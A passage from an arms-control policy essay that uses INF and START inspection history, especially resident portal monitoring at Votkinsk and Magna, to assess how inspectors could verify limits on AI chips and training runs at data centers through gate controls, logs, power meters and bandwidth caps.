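How long this takes depends on how the inspectors read the numbers. If two inspectors need ten minutes per rack, a team of ten working in pairs could check 30 racks an hour. The team would need about two hours for 57 racks, nine for 267 and 29 for 877. The 29-hour inspection would exceed INF's normal limit but would be allowed if the escorts agreed to the extra eight hours.

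Ten minutes is plausible only if the team can read the serial numbers electronically or from labels on the front of each tray. Chips usually sit beneath cooling equipment, so reading a number printed on the chip would mean switching the tray off and pulling it out. The team could do that with a handful of trays to check that the labels match the chips, and use the quicker method for the rest.

The chance of discovering missing chips is the chance that inspectors visit the site multiplied by the chance that they find a false rack there. If 5% of the racks at one site are false and inspectors open 57 racks at each site they visit, the chance in a year is 51% × 95%, or 49%. It rises to 74% over two years and 87% over three if the racks stay false.

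These odds are good against a state that removes chips and leaves the gaps unfilled, but worse against one that fills them with chips borrowed from another declared site when inspectors arrive. The freeze on movements was meant to prevent this.

### What a freeze would mean in a data center

A freeze on hardware would be fairly simple. Within an hour of the team naming the site, the operator would stop chips, trays, racks and storage drives from entering or leaving. Guards could not check only large containers, as under the missile treaties, because a chip fits in a briefcase. They would have to search bags for electronics, which some data centers already do.

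Repairs would need an exception. The operator would want to replace the 14 or so chips that fail in a day, and could put the failed chips in the sealed store with earlier ones. New START had a comparable exception for emergency work on a missile, launcher, submarine or bomber, although the other side could then cancel the inspection.

Freezing the computing is harder. Stopping every program would preserve the evidence, but under both treaties inspectors had to avoid disrupting a site's operations unnecessarily, and a commercial data center may have millions of users. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, stopping 100,000 of them for a day would cost $4.8 million. An operator might also lose customers, since any inspection of the site would cause an outage without warning.

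A milder rule would let the programs continue but forbid the operator from deleting anything. At the start of the freeze, the operator would save a list of every running program, the chips it was using and the customer it belonged to. Inspectors would receive the list on arrival and compare it with what they found.

Nobody from the other side is present when this freeze begins. A satellite might photograph a truck that left a missile base during the nine or 24 hours before the inspectors arrived, but it cannot see an operator delete a file at a data center.

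### Training runs that end between visits

With 18 visits a year spread over 35 sites, the mean gap between visits to the same site is 35/18 years, or about 710 days. In that time, the illustrative cluster could complete 59 consecutive runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

An inspector would be unlikely to arrive during a secret run. The chance of a visit to a given site during a 12-day run is 18/35 × 12/365, or 1.7%. For a 58-day run, it is 8%.

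Even those figures are too favorable to the inspectors, because the operator would have warning. Under New START's timetable, it would know that a team was coming to the country at least 32 hours before the team landed, and might have another 24 hours after learning that the team had chosen its site. It could use that time to stop the run, save the model elsewhere and start some permitted work.

Moving the model would take very little of that time. The operator could send a two-terabyte model to another building in ten seconds at the 1.6 terabits per second in the sample declaration, or in 17 minutes at 1% of that speed. The data needed to resume training would be several times larger, but the operator could still move it well before the inspectors arrived.

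Cutting the notice period from 24 hours to the nine hours used under the INF Treaty would achieve very little. Unless inspectors are already stationed nearby, their travel time alone gives an operator enough time to remove software.

New START had another loophole that would matter more for data centers. A party could temporarily exempt a site from inspection in exceptional circumstances, such as a military operation or a natural disaster, if it explained why to the other side. A data center could finish a 12-day run during a two-week closure, whereas a missile base would hold much the same missiles when it reopened.

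Visits alone would therefore check the chips but not how the operator uses them.

### Records that last until the next visit

The agreement could require operators to log when every large program started and stopped, how many chips it used, how much power the site drew and how much data left the site. Destroying these records before inspectors had examined them would be a violation. An operator that erased the records of a 12-day run on 100,000 chips would then have to explain how the chips had been used during that time.

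With logs, one visit lets inspectors check the entire period since the previous visit. The chance that they examine the records of a given run is 51% within a year and 76% within two years, whether the run took 12 days or 58.

The operator would have to keep the logs until the next inspection rather than for a fixed time. With 18 visits a year, chosen as described above, a site has a 6% chance of going four years without an inspection, so a two-year limit would sometimes let the operator delete logs before inspectors had seen them.

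Logs have two weaknesses. The owner who writes them may falsify them, and whether inspectors could detect this depends on how they analyze the logs and what other evidence they can compare them with. Logs may also reveal a violation too late. If inspectors find a secret training run a year after it ended, the state has already had the model for a year.

Sealed recorders would help with the first problem. For example, the two sides could jointly install a device on the power supply to record power use, and inspectors could read it on each visit. INF inspectors carried seals that showed tampering, and the parties kept inspection equipment in airport storage that neither side could open alone. A device that ran unattended for months between visits would go further than these measures, and the inspected party would want proof that it recorded nothing else.

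A power recorder could reveal 12 days of heavy use that the operator had left out of its logs, though it would probably not show whether the chips were training a model or serving users. It could send a short daily summary to both governments, so they could ask about an unexplained peak within days. It would also keep working when inspectors could not travel, as in 2020.

### Random repeats and larger quotas

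A site manager should never be able to assume that a recent inspection makes another unlikely that year. New START gave some grounds for that assumption because it limited repeat inspections. Each year, a side could make a second Type One inspection at no more than two sites, and could make no more than two Type Two inspections at any one site. A team that went directly from one inspection to another also could not choose the site it had just inspected.

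If inspectors instead picked the site for each visit at random from all 35, every site would always have a 1 in 35 chance of being next, even the day after an inspection. Some sites would get more than one visit, so the chance that a given site gets at least one in a year would drop from 51% to 41%.

Inspectors looking for missing chips do better to spread their visits across sites, because a single visit to each site can reveal a shortage. The threat of a quick return is more useful against an operator that plans to start a secret run as soon as the team leaves. The agreement could serve both aims by reserving a few of the 18 visits for recently inspected sites.

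Negotiators could also raise the quota. The next table shows how many random visits a year across 35 sites the inspecting party would need for a team to arrive at the right site during a secret run. The numbers apply only if the inspectors recognize the run when they see it, which the notice period makes doubtful.

| Length of run | Visits a year for a 50% chance | Visits a year for a 95% chance |
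|---|---|---|
| 12 days | About 740 | About 3,200 |
| 58 days | About 150 | About 660 |

The smallest of these figures has a precedent in the INF Treaty, under which the United States expected to conduct more than 150 inspections in the first year, according to Harahan. Harahan also reports early estimates of up to 400 people and over $120 million a year for the whole American effort, including escorts and the resident team. New START's rules would not allow 150 inspections a year, because each side could have only one under way on the other's territory at a time and a visit could take about three days from landing to departure. That leaves room for roughly 120 a year.

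No precedent comes close to 3,200 visits. At that rate, a new team would arrive at each site every four days, and stationing inspectors there permanently would be cheaper.

Reliable logs would make a much smaller quota useful. Inspectors could examine every site's records once a year with 35 visits, less than twice the New START quota and far fewer than the United States carried out in INF's first year. If negotiators had to choose, they would do better to insist on tamper-resistant records than on hundreds of extra visits.

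## Resident inspectors at the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

INF stationed inspectors permanently at only two factories. From July 1988, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Ural Mountains, and Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. Both teams watched what came out of the gates day and night but could not go inside. This is called perimeter and portal continuous monitoring, usually shortened to portal monitoring.

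### Two missiles that looked alike

The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant had assembled three of the missiles that INF banned, among them the SS-20. It also assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that INF permitted, and Soviet negotiators said it would keep doing so. According to Harahan, the SS-20 and SS-25 had similar first stages. Their canisters were similar in size and weight and left the plant in similar railcars. A satellite photograph of a railcar would not show which missile was inside.

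The missiles differed further up. The SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 meters long, while the SS-25 had three, the second 3.07 meters long. To be sure that no SS-20 left the plant disguised as an SS-25, inspectors had to detect a 20-centimeter difference inside a closed canister.

Short-notice inspections could not do this because they did not cover missile factories, and at bases, inspectors could examine a permitted missile's canister only from the outside. The two sides could agree to closer examination only at the factory gate.

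Soviet negotiators proposed that Americans at Votkinsk use sensors and imaging devices on large railcars. After long negotiations, the two sides wrote this into the treaty. They also agreed that the Americans could have eight canisters a year opened to check for SS-20s hidden in SS-25 canisters.

### What the residents could do

The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) let each side monitor any plant where the other assembled a missile with a stage that outwardly resembled a stage of a banned one. This right lasted 13 years, starting 30 days after the treaty entered into force. The United States had no such plant, so for reciprocity it opened its Magna plant to Soviet inspectors. The Hercules Corporation had made motors for the banned Pershing II there until 1987.

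If neither side assembled a missile of this kind for 12 months in a row after the treaty's second year, both would lose the right to monitor until assembly resumed. Votkinsk kept producing missiles, and the monitoring lasted the full 13 years.

The inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, allowed each side up to 30 resident inspectors at the other's plant. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter. Each plant could have no more than two exits besides the main portal, both with sensors. Anything large enough to be a banned missile had to leave through the main portal. Aircraft could not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency.

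The inspecting party could install scales, cameras, measuring equipment, an imaging system and devices to authenticate the data. The inspected party could not interfere with this equipment. It could reject any proposed resident inspector it found unacceptable.

This arrangement worked without access to the plant because a missile is of little military use until it leaves the factory and is too large to carry out unnoticed. The Soviet Union could keep its assembly methods secret and still show what it was shipping.

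### One railcar, from the gate to release

A railcar leaving Votkinsk went through these steps:

1. Before a large, heavy shipment reached the portal, the Soviet side declared whether it contained a missile or stage at least as big and heavy as the banned ones.
2. The car stopped at the American compound, and the inspectors measured it. They also had the right to weigh it, although the United States decided not to install scales. If the car was too small to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage, it could go.
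3. If the Soviet side had declared that a large car held no missile, the inspectors looked inside. The escorts had to prove that any large container or covered object was not a banned missile.
4. If the Soviet side had declared a missile, the inspectors climbed in and measured the canister's length and diameter.
5. From March 1990, a cable pulled the car through CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that measured the missile's second stage.
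6. Up to eight times a year, the inspectors could choose a canister for the Soviet side to open. The missile stayed inside while they checked the length and diameter of its stages.
7. An escort certified the measurements and the car left. Within three days of the end of each month, the American team leader handed over a report that included the number of cars declared to hold missiles.

The protocol allowed a permitted missile to have at most one stage that was outwardly similar to a stage of a banned type. The SS-25 complied because only its first stage resembled the SS-20's.

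Until CargoScan worked, inspectors could tell which missile was inside a canister only by opening it. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and inspectors opened eight at random. They would have had a 10% chance of finding a single SS-20 among the 80, and a 67% chance of finding at least one if there were ten. X-raying every missile would catch even one SS-20, provided the machine could reliably measure a 20-centimeter difference. This helps explain why Washington did not consider the monitoring fully operational without CargoScan.

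### Two years of preparation

Neither country had ever agreed to allow round-the-clock foreign inspection of one of its weapons factories. Between March and May 1988, officials met in Washington, Moscow and Vienna for week-long technical talks on procedures, housing and the transport of equipment. A Soviet delegation toured the Magna plant in April, then flew to Albuquerque to examine a full-scale model of the equipment planned for Votkinsk. Two weeks later, Americans visited Votkinsk, watched a test of the rail scales and examined the Soviet device for measuring missile stages.

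At Magna, Hercules put a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around 185 acres of a working rocket motor plant. The United States built a single road for vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. All employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and on security. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who directed the American inspection agency, said escorts would stay with the Soviet inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more."

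Votkinsk was harder because it was a closed city about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. The Americans had to list every item for the compound in official documents and ship it to Moscow for Soviet officials to check before sending it on to Votkinsk. In January 1989, ten American cargo flights landed at the nearest large city, where it was -38°F, and Soviet crews helped unload them.

The treaty required each side to make a permanent monitoring system possible within six months of entry into force. By mid-October 1988, the Soviet inspectors at Magna were watching traffic from their own prefabricated building. By June 1989, a year after entry into force, the Americans at Votkinsk were using traffic lights, television cameras and infrared sensors that measured passing vehicles, but CargoScan took another nine months.

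### Who did the work, and what it cost

The first American team at Votkinsk had 24 members, including five who had arrived early to survey the site. The US government wanted to keep the new inspection agency small, so it hired the Hughes Technical Services Company to supply up to 23 of the 30 residents under a $1.8 million contract. The contractors included engineers, electronics technicians, Russian linguists, medical staff and cooks. Military officers and agency civilians commanded the site and handled treaty matters with Soviet officials.

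In the first weeks, each shift at Votkinsk had a duty officer and three inspectors. Keeping four people on duty at all times takes 672 hours a week, or about 17 people working 40 hours each. That leaves 13 of the team's 30 members to cover everything else, including repairs, translation, meals and leave, which explains why a single plant needed such a large team.

The inspected party built the resident inspectors' housing, and the inspecting party paid for it and for their upkeep. The Soviet apartments near Magna cost $1.6 million, or about $53,000 for each of the 30 inspectors, and had a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Americans at Votkinsk had three dormitories, an office building, a warehouse and a sauna on a compound of about two and a half acres, some 50 yards from the plant's main exit.

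Reciprocity affected even small decisions. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah, and the two American commanders who took turns at Votkinsk often flew there to see the situation for themselves. Both commanders were senior officers who spoke fluent Russian and had served as military attachés in Moscow.

### Daily life at the two gates

Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles passed in and out of the Magna plant. Soviet inspectors watched every vehicle that left and stopped those carrying cargo that the United States had declared to be at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II. They checked the cargo with a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod. The original limits were 3.68 meters in length and 1.02 meters in diameter. In December 1989, the two governments lowered the length limit to 3.25 meters in a Memorandum of Agreement that also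 settled many other details of monitoring at both plants.

The Soviet Union chose not to install an imaging system at Magna. The American inspectors at Votkinsk had the same treaty rights as the Soviet team but a more complicated job, because the plant still made a missile that resembled a banned one.

At Votkinsk, American inspectors patrolled the 4.7-kilometer perimeter, always in pairs. Soviet escorts and interpreters attended every measurement. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the team in 1991, also worked 12-hour shifts several times a week watching the traffic. Inspectors had to request permission 24 hours before leaving the compound, and by her account about half of the requests were refused. An escort accompanied them on every outing, and the protocol limited leisure trips to within 50 kilometers of the site.

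Resident inspectors got to know the people around them far better than visiting inspectors could. Soviet inspectors in Utah spoke to clubs and church groups, although they were not allowed to visit private homes. At Votkinsk, the monitoring led to at least six marriages, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. This familiarity probably helped keep small disputes from growing, but it would also have worried any security service responsible for the plant.

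### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

American engineers finished installing CargoScan in January 1990, tested it and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the joint operating procedures, the arrangements for X-ray safety and the way the machine stored images on magnetic tape. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered that the treaty and the Memorandum of Agreement already authorized the machine and its procedures.

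On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors measured it in the usual way, and Peterson asked for a scan, but the Soviet side refused. By agreement, workers moved the car into a building in the American compound, where it stayed for more than a week while the two governments argued.

Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, writes in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that during the wait, the Soviet side feared that powerful X-rays could affect the missile's solid fuel and that the images might reveal design details. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that Moscow wanted the machine to photograph only as much of the missile as it needed to establish the dimensions. The Soviet Defense Ministry also charged the factory for late deliveries, and Lifflander recalls Soviet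 officials asking, half in jest, whether the Americans would help with the bill, which had reached $27,000.

On the evening of 9 March, the plant's officials said that the car would leave without an X-ray. Peterson recorded that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its rights, and asked for the canister to be opened. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, as an SS-25 should have. Two more railcars carrying missiles left that day after manual inspection, also without X-rays.

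Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. Each government then sent experts to Votkinsk, and in five days they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns. According to Harahan, the changes did not reduce what the machine could do under the Memorandum of Agreement. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning railcars.

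Lifflander says the American side classed the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. The US government's 1991 report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance, which Harahan cites, still included it. The missing scans of three missiles probably did little lasting damage, since inspectors had measured all three canisters and opened at least one. If the Soviet Union had also refused to open that canister, the Americans would have had very little evidence that it contained an SS-25.

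The dispute illustrates how a treaty right is of little use until both sides agree on the equipment. The United States had the right to take images from the start, and Soviet negotiators had originally suggested imaging. The Americans still went without it for the first 20 months of monitoring, mostly because the machine and its procedures took so long to prepare. When the machine was ready, the Soviet side wanted proof that it would measure a missile without revealing how to build one.

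### What the monitoring found

Harahan's account of the first three years reports no banned missile leaving either plant. This is consistent with the Soviet Union's destruction of its declared SS-20s on schedule. But the account can't show how much the monitors contributed. Moscow might have stopped making SS-20s anyway, or the presence of 30 American monitors might have deterred it from trying to smuggle them out.

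The Americans at Votkinsk also counted the missiles that left the plant each month, including the SS-25s that INF did not limit. A satellite could only have estimated this number.

Portal monitoring could not reveal missiles that had left the plant before monitoring began, or missiles made at an undeclared plant. In the same weeks as the X-ray dispute, it emerged that East Germany had 24 SS-23s, a banned type that Votkinsk had once assembled. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect.

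### Portal monitoring under START I

The negotiators of START I followed the INF experience closely and included portal monitoring, but for a different purpose. At Votkinsk, INF monitors had to show that no banned missile was hidden among the permitted ones. START I permitted mobile intercontinental missiles but limited how many a state could keep in reserve, away from their launchers. Counting new missiles at the factory gate helped the United States check that limit.

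According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, Americans began START monitoring in January 1995 at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd, a Ukrainian plant that had assembled the SS-24. Ukraine and the United States ended monitoring at Pavlograd after five months. At Votkinsk, Americans monitored under both INF and START until INF's inspection rights expired in 2001, and then under START alone.

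Under START, the monitors measured each canister, examined it visually and recorded the missile's unique identifier, but the treaty did not allow X-ray images. Their equipment was fairly basic. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists infrared and magnetic sensors, barriers, floodlights, traffic lights, tape measures and measuring rods.

START I also gave the inspected party more say over monitors who would live at its factory than over short-term inspectors. Under the *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, it could object to an inspector only because of a criminal charge, a conviction or a past expulsion, but it could object to any monitor it found unacceptable.

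Russia had the right to monitor the plant at Promontory, Utah, where Thiokol assembled the Peacekeeper missile. It lost that right on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States reported that Peacekeeper production had ended. INF monitoring at Magna stopped five weeks later. Russia then had no monitors at any American missile plant for the next eight and a half years, although Americans were still monitoring one in Russia.

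The monitors left Votkinsk when START I expired in December 2009. New START did not bring them back.

### Forty-eight hours' notice instead

New START replaced the resident inspectors with notifications. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left Votkinsk. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia also gave notice when the missile reached its destination, so American satellites could look for it at both places. The missile became subject to the treaty as soon as it left the plant.

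| | INF | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the factory gate | Up to 30 residents | Up to 30 residents | No inspectors |
| Notice of departure | Declaration before the car reached the portal | Monitors saw the missile leave | 48 hours before it left |
| Check on the missile | X-rays from March 1990 and eight openings a year | Measurement and visual inspection of each canister | None at the factory |
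| Serial number | None required | Monitors recorded it at the gate | Owner declared it; inspectors could check it at a base |

The best argument for the change is that New START did not limit missiles in storage. An extra missile in a Russian warehouse would have mattered under the treaty only once Russia put it in a launcher, and American inspectors could check launchers and warheads at the bases. The old arrangement also required Russia to host up to 30 foreigners at one of its most important factories, while Russia had no equivalent presence in the United States.

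Notices might also be enough to deter large-scale cheating. Suppose satellites had only a 20% chance of detecting a missile that left the plant unannounced. A single missile would probably go undetected. But if Russia sent out ten at different times, and each departure carried the same independent risk, the United States would have an 89% chance of detecting at least one.

That last assumption overstates what satellites can do. A plant could send out unannounced missiles on a cloudy night, or when no satellite was overhead, since orbits are predictable. Even a clear photograph would show a railcar but not its contents. Notices come from the missiles' owner, and the other side needs to find the missiles the owner doesn't report. Inspectors at a gate see every large shipment, whether or not the owner would have reported it.

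The change also made it harder to detect two missiles with the same serial number. At Votkinsk, the monitors had recorded the number on every new missile as it left, so a repeated number would have appeared in their records. Without the monitors, the United States depended on Russia's list and on finding both missiles during inspections at bases.

The exchange was reasonable for New START, though it had drawbacks. It would have been a poor one for INF, because a single banned missile violated that treaty wherever it was stored. An agreement that counts every AI chip, including those in storage, would resemble INF in this respect, so a notice from the factory's owner would be a weak substitute for an inspector at the gate.

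## Portal monitoring at a data center

The monitors at Votkinsk watched for one kind of object, which was too big to leave unnoticed. Resident inspectors at a data center would watch four things: equipment passing through the gates in both directions, electricity coming in, heat going out, and data moving through the cables. They could measure all four without entering the computer halls, much as the INF teams measured railcars without entering the plant.

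### Chips through the gates

INF inspectors could let through any vehicle too small to hold a missile stage without searching it. At a data center, people could carry chips out in hand luggage. If ten employees each took one chip a day, they would have 200 after 20 working days, enough to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 58 days of computing. The gate would therefore need bag searches and X-ray scanners. The inspected party's own guards would probably do the searching while the inspectors watched.

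Traffic in both directions matters because departing chips could supply a hidden cluster and arriving chips could give the site more capacity than it has declared. A storage drive could also carry a finished model out.

Joint control of a delivery might work like this:

1. The operator announces the delivery and lists the serial numbers. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of any transfer, approval from the agreement's technical body and a chance for inspectors to observe.
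2. The truck stops at the portal, where inspectors and escorts compare the serial numbers with the list.
3. The inspectors seal the crates, and check the seals again when the operator unpacks them.
4. Failed chips go into the sealed store to await destruction.

The work is manageable. At ten minutes a rack, two inspectors could check in all 1,389 racks of the illustrative cluster in 29 eight-hour shifts. The operator replaces about 14 chips a day and could not give 14 days' notice for each one, but it could keep spares inside the fence. The 500 spares in the sample declaration would last about five weeks, so one announced delivery a month would be enough.

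With a reliable gate, inspectors could keep a running count of chips by adding arrivals to the initial count and subtracting departures. They would no longer need to open 877 racks to have a 95% chance of noticing that three were missing. An operator also couldn't borrow chips from another site to fill gaps before an inspection, because the inspectors would see them arrive.

### Seals and cameras

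Seals and cameras would help detect what inspectors at the gate missed. A seal on a rack shows whether someone has opened the rack, but can't stop them from doing so. Cameras would show anyone adding, removing or altering chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that the inspectors install their own, pointed at the chips. These measures go further than portal monitoring did under INF, because someone has to enter the halls to install and maintain them.

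Inspectors have plenty of experience with both cameras and seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place around the world, according to IAEA figures cited by Scher and colleagues. But nuclear material can sit untouched for years, while a data center needs constant repairs. If each of the 14 daily failures meant breaking one seal, a single site would use about 5,100 new seals a year, more than a fifth of the IAEA's worldwide total. Cameras would be more practical for racks in daily use, and seals for storerooms and idle equipment.

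*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives joint control of the gates its highest feasibility rating and estimates that it would take less than two years to set up. Ordinary fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Tamper-evident seals, packaging and similar measures get the same rating but an estimate of one to five years, partly because some versions would need new chips. A high rating means only that the technology presents no major obstacle. The estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart call most of them quick, low-confidence judgments.

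### Electricity in and heat out

A meter on the main power supply would show when the chips were working and roughly how hard. It could also show that a site had used too little electricity to complete a large run. The illustrative 200-megawatt cluster would use about 56 gigawatt-hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, or 44 at 50%. If it used only 20 gigawatt-hours in a month, it could hardly have completed that run in that time.

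Heat provides a second measurement of power use, since nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. At a water-cooled site, a flow of one tonne of water per second that warms by 10°C carries away about 42 megawatts, so removing 200 megawatts takes about 4.8 tonnes per second. If the water carried away much more heat than the metered electricity could produce, inspectors would look for a hidden generator or a cable that bypassed the meter.

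Neither measurement shows which model the chips are running, or whether they are training it or serving users. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection. Large training runs tend to draw high power steadily for long periods, but so do climate simulations and some financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

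Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity does better. Ansari reports 95% accuracy at identifying AI training across ten model designs, in tests where nobody tried to disguise the workload. Even at that accuracy, a system that classified 35 sites once a day would make about 640 mistakes a year. An operator with something to hide would also try to disguise its workload. In one example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and serving users uses 20%. An operator could train at half speed to look like a site serving users, and its 12-day run would then take 24 days.

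Small runs are even harder to see in the site's power use. Training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or less than 0.1% of the illustrative site's power. A run on 2,000 of the site's chips would break a cap of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days while using 2% of its power, and a hot afternoon could easily change the cooling load by more than that.

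Inspectors could also use the meter to look for undeclared chips, by comparing the site's power consumption with what the declared chips should use. A 5% error in the predicted consumption would be 10 megawatts, enough to run 5,000 extra chips. Those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in 23 days. Predictions are less accurate if a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers, which is why Scher and colleagues want AI chips housed separately where possible. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use among the problems researchers still have to solve.

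### Data through the cables

Inspectors at a missile portal did not have to monitor communications cables. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not its design, so the Soviet Union could have sent the blueprints out of Votkinsk by telephone without violating the treaty. An AI agreement would prohibit the model file itself, which can leave a data center through a cable without passing through a gate.

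The time needed to send a model out of a data center over a network depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. A model with 10^12 parameters (weights) at two bytes each is 2 terabytes, or 1.6×10^13 bits. Sending it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

A limit of 10 megabits per second would make it harder to hide a model before an inspection. On a New START timetable, the operator might have 60 hours between the first notice and the team's arrival, enough to send about 270 gigabytes, or 14% of the file. Compression could defeat the limit, however. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work suggesting that a model could be compressed to about one bit per parameter, if the recipient could retrain it to repair the damage. The file would then be 125 gigabytes and take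 28 hours to send. An employee could carry the model out faster on a 2-terabyte pocket drive, so a limit on the cables is worth little unless guards also search for drives at the gate.

Inspectors who monitored only the cables would usually learn how much data had passed but not what it contained, because operators encrypt it. Recording the traffic between chips could reveal more about what the chips were computing, but that requires equipment inside the data halls.

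A site that serves customers needs a faster connection than 10 megabits per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates the traffic of 128 H100 chips running Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. The chips take in about 85 kilobytes of text per second when mostly reading and send out about 17 when mostly writing. Scaled up to the illustrative cluster, that is roughly 1.3 gigabits per second in and 0.27 out, before any network overhead. The sample declaration lists 1.6 terabits per second, so a site that handled only text could manage with about a thousandth of its connection. But a connection fast enough to serve customers at this scale, sending 0.27 gigabits per second, could also send out the 2-terabyte model in 17 hours.

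### Keeping a site out of a larger run

A bandwidth cap could also help stop several sites, each too small to break the limit quickly, from training one model together. In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites exchange their corrections to the weights and average them. The corrections are about as large as the model itself, so each site has to send and receive 2 terabytes per step. If a step takes 6.2 seconds, as in the Llama example, even the 1.6 terabits per second in the sample declaration would be too slow.

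The cap is weaker if sites need to communicate less, which they can achieve by training separately for many steps between exchanges and by compressing what they send. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that each method cuts communication a hundredfold, so each site would send 20 gigabytes every 620 seconds. The table shows how long an exchange would take, and how much it would slow the run if the sites could train and communicate at the same time.

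| Cap per site | Ordinary method: 2 TB every 6.2 seconds | Low-communication method: 20 GB every 620 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours; 2,600 times slower | 160 seconds; no slowdown |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days; 260,000 times slower | 4.4 hours; 26 times slower |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days; 2.6 million times slower | 44 hours; 260 times slower |

All three caps would make a joint run unworkable with the ordinary method, but a cap of 1 gigabit per second would not slow a run that used the low-communication method.

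The experiments behind these assumptions date from 2023 and 2024 and used small models. In one, sites trained a model of 150 million parameters for 500 steps between exchanges and got results similar to ordinary training. In a follow-up with 1.1 billion parameters, results were slightly worse than ordinary training with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500. A separate experiment compressed the exchanged data 117 times without loss, but only while fine-tuning an already trained model. These experiments don't prove that the savings from less frequent exchanges and from compression can be multiplied for a model of 10^12 parameters, but a cap set in late 2026 would be unwise to assume that the methods had stopped improving.

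More recent verification proposals allow for improvements in distributed training. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption, which they do not try to prove, that training across many sites will lose very little efficiency. They conclude that inspectors would have to monitor small data centers as well as large ones. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into distributed training. Their draft also treats separate machines as one cluster if the total bandwidth between them exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a slower network. The second condition is essential because even a connection of 25 gigabits per second could carry the 20-gigabyte exchange in 6.4 seconds.

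Sites could also divide the model by layers, so that each site does part of every calculation and passes the result on. This requires sending much less data than exchanging all the corrections. But if sites had to pass on 5,000 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), a 1 megabit per second connection would limit training to 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression and other efficiencies made this a hundred times faster, training would be about 2,000 times slower than it was for Llama.

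Caps would work less well if developers used most of their computation to generate training data. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. A site could generate the attempts and send them elsewhere as text, which needs very little bandwidth and looks much like ordinary responses to customers.

### Caps inside the building

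A cap on the external cables does not stop a cluster large enough to train a model by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes caps inside the building. The operator would divide the chips into groups of about 128, with fast links within each group and only 1 megabit per second between a group and everything else. Each group could still answer questions in text, but it could not exchange training updates with the others fast enough for a large training run. The paper gives the proposal its highest feasibility rating and estimates that it would take less than two years.

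A limit of 1 megabit per second would hamper a commercial site considerably. A one-megabyte image would take eight seconds to send, and the group could not deliver a single high-definition video stream. Loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days, so the operator would need a switch that allowed occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours.

That exception looks safe against joint training. About 28,000 training steps of 6.2 seconds each fit into 48 hours, far more than the 500 steps between exchanges that the early experiments tried. It is much less safe against someone removing a model, because 2 terabytes can leave in 40 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. The fast setting would therefore have to be limited to incoming data.

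Inspectors would also have to look for hidden connections. A 5G phone can transmit at around 500 megabits per second, 500 times the proposed cap, so each group might need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Inspectors could hardly check the enclosures, switches and cables from the perimeter.

### Where to station inspectors

If each of 35 data centers had a resident team as large as Votkinsk's, each side would need 1,050 inspectors abroad. Teams could be smaller where instruments do most of the monitoring. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Guarding one gate around the clock takes about four people working 40 hours a week, so two inspectors could not do it, but they could review recordings and respond to alarms. The parties would probably still have to limit resident teams to a few data centers.

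| Place | What residents could record | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The few largest clusters | Chips in and out, power, volume of data | What the chips compute, and everything at smaller sites |
| Chip factories | Wafers leaving the plant | How many chips on each wafer work |
| Packaging plants | Finished chips and their serial numbers | Chips made before monitoring began, and undeclared plants |

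The largest clusters are the obvious place to station resident inspectors under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because only a very large site, or several sites together, could exceed it in a few months. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors at the five largest sites would cover a tiny fraction of the places where a breach could happen.

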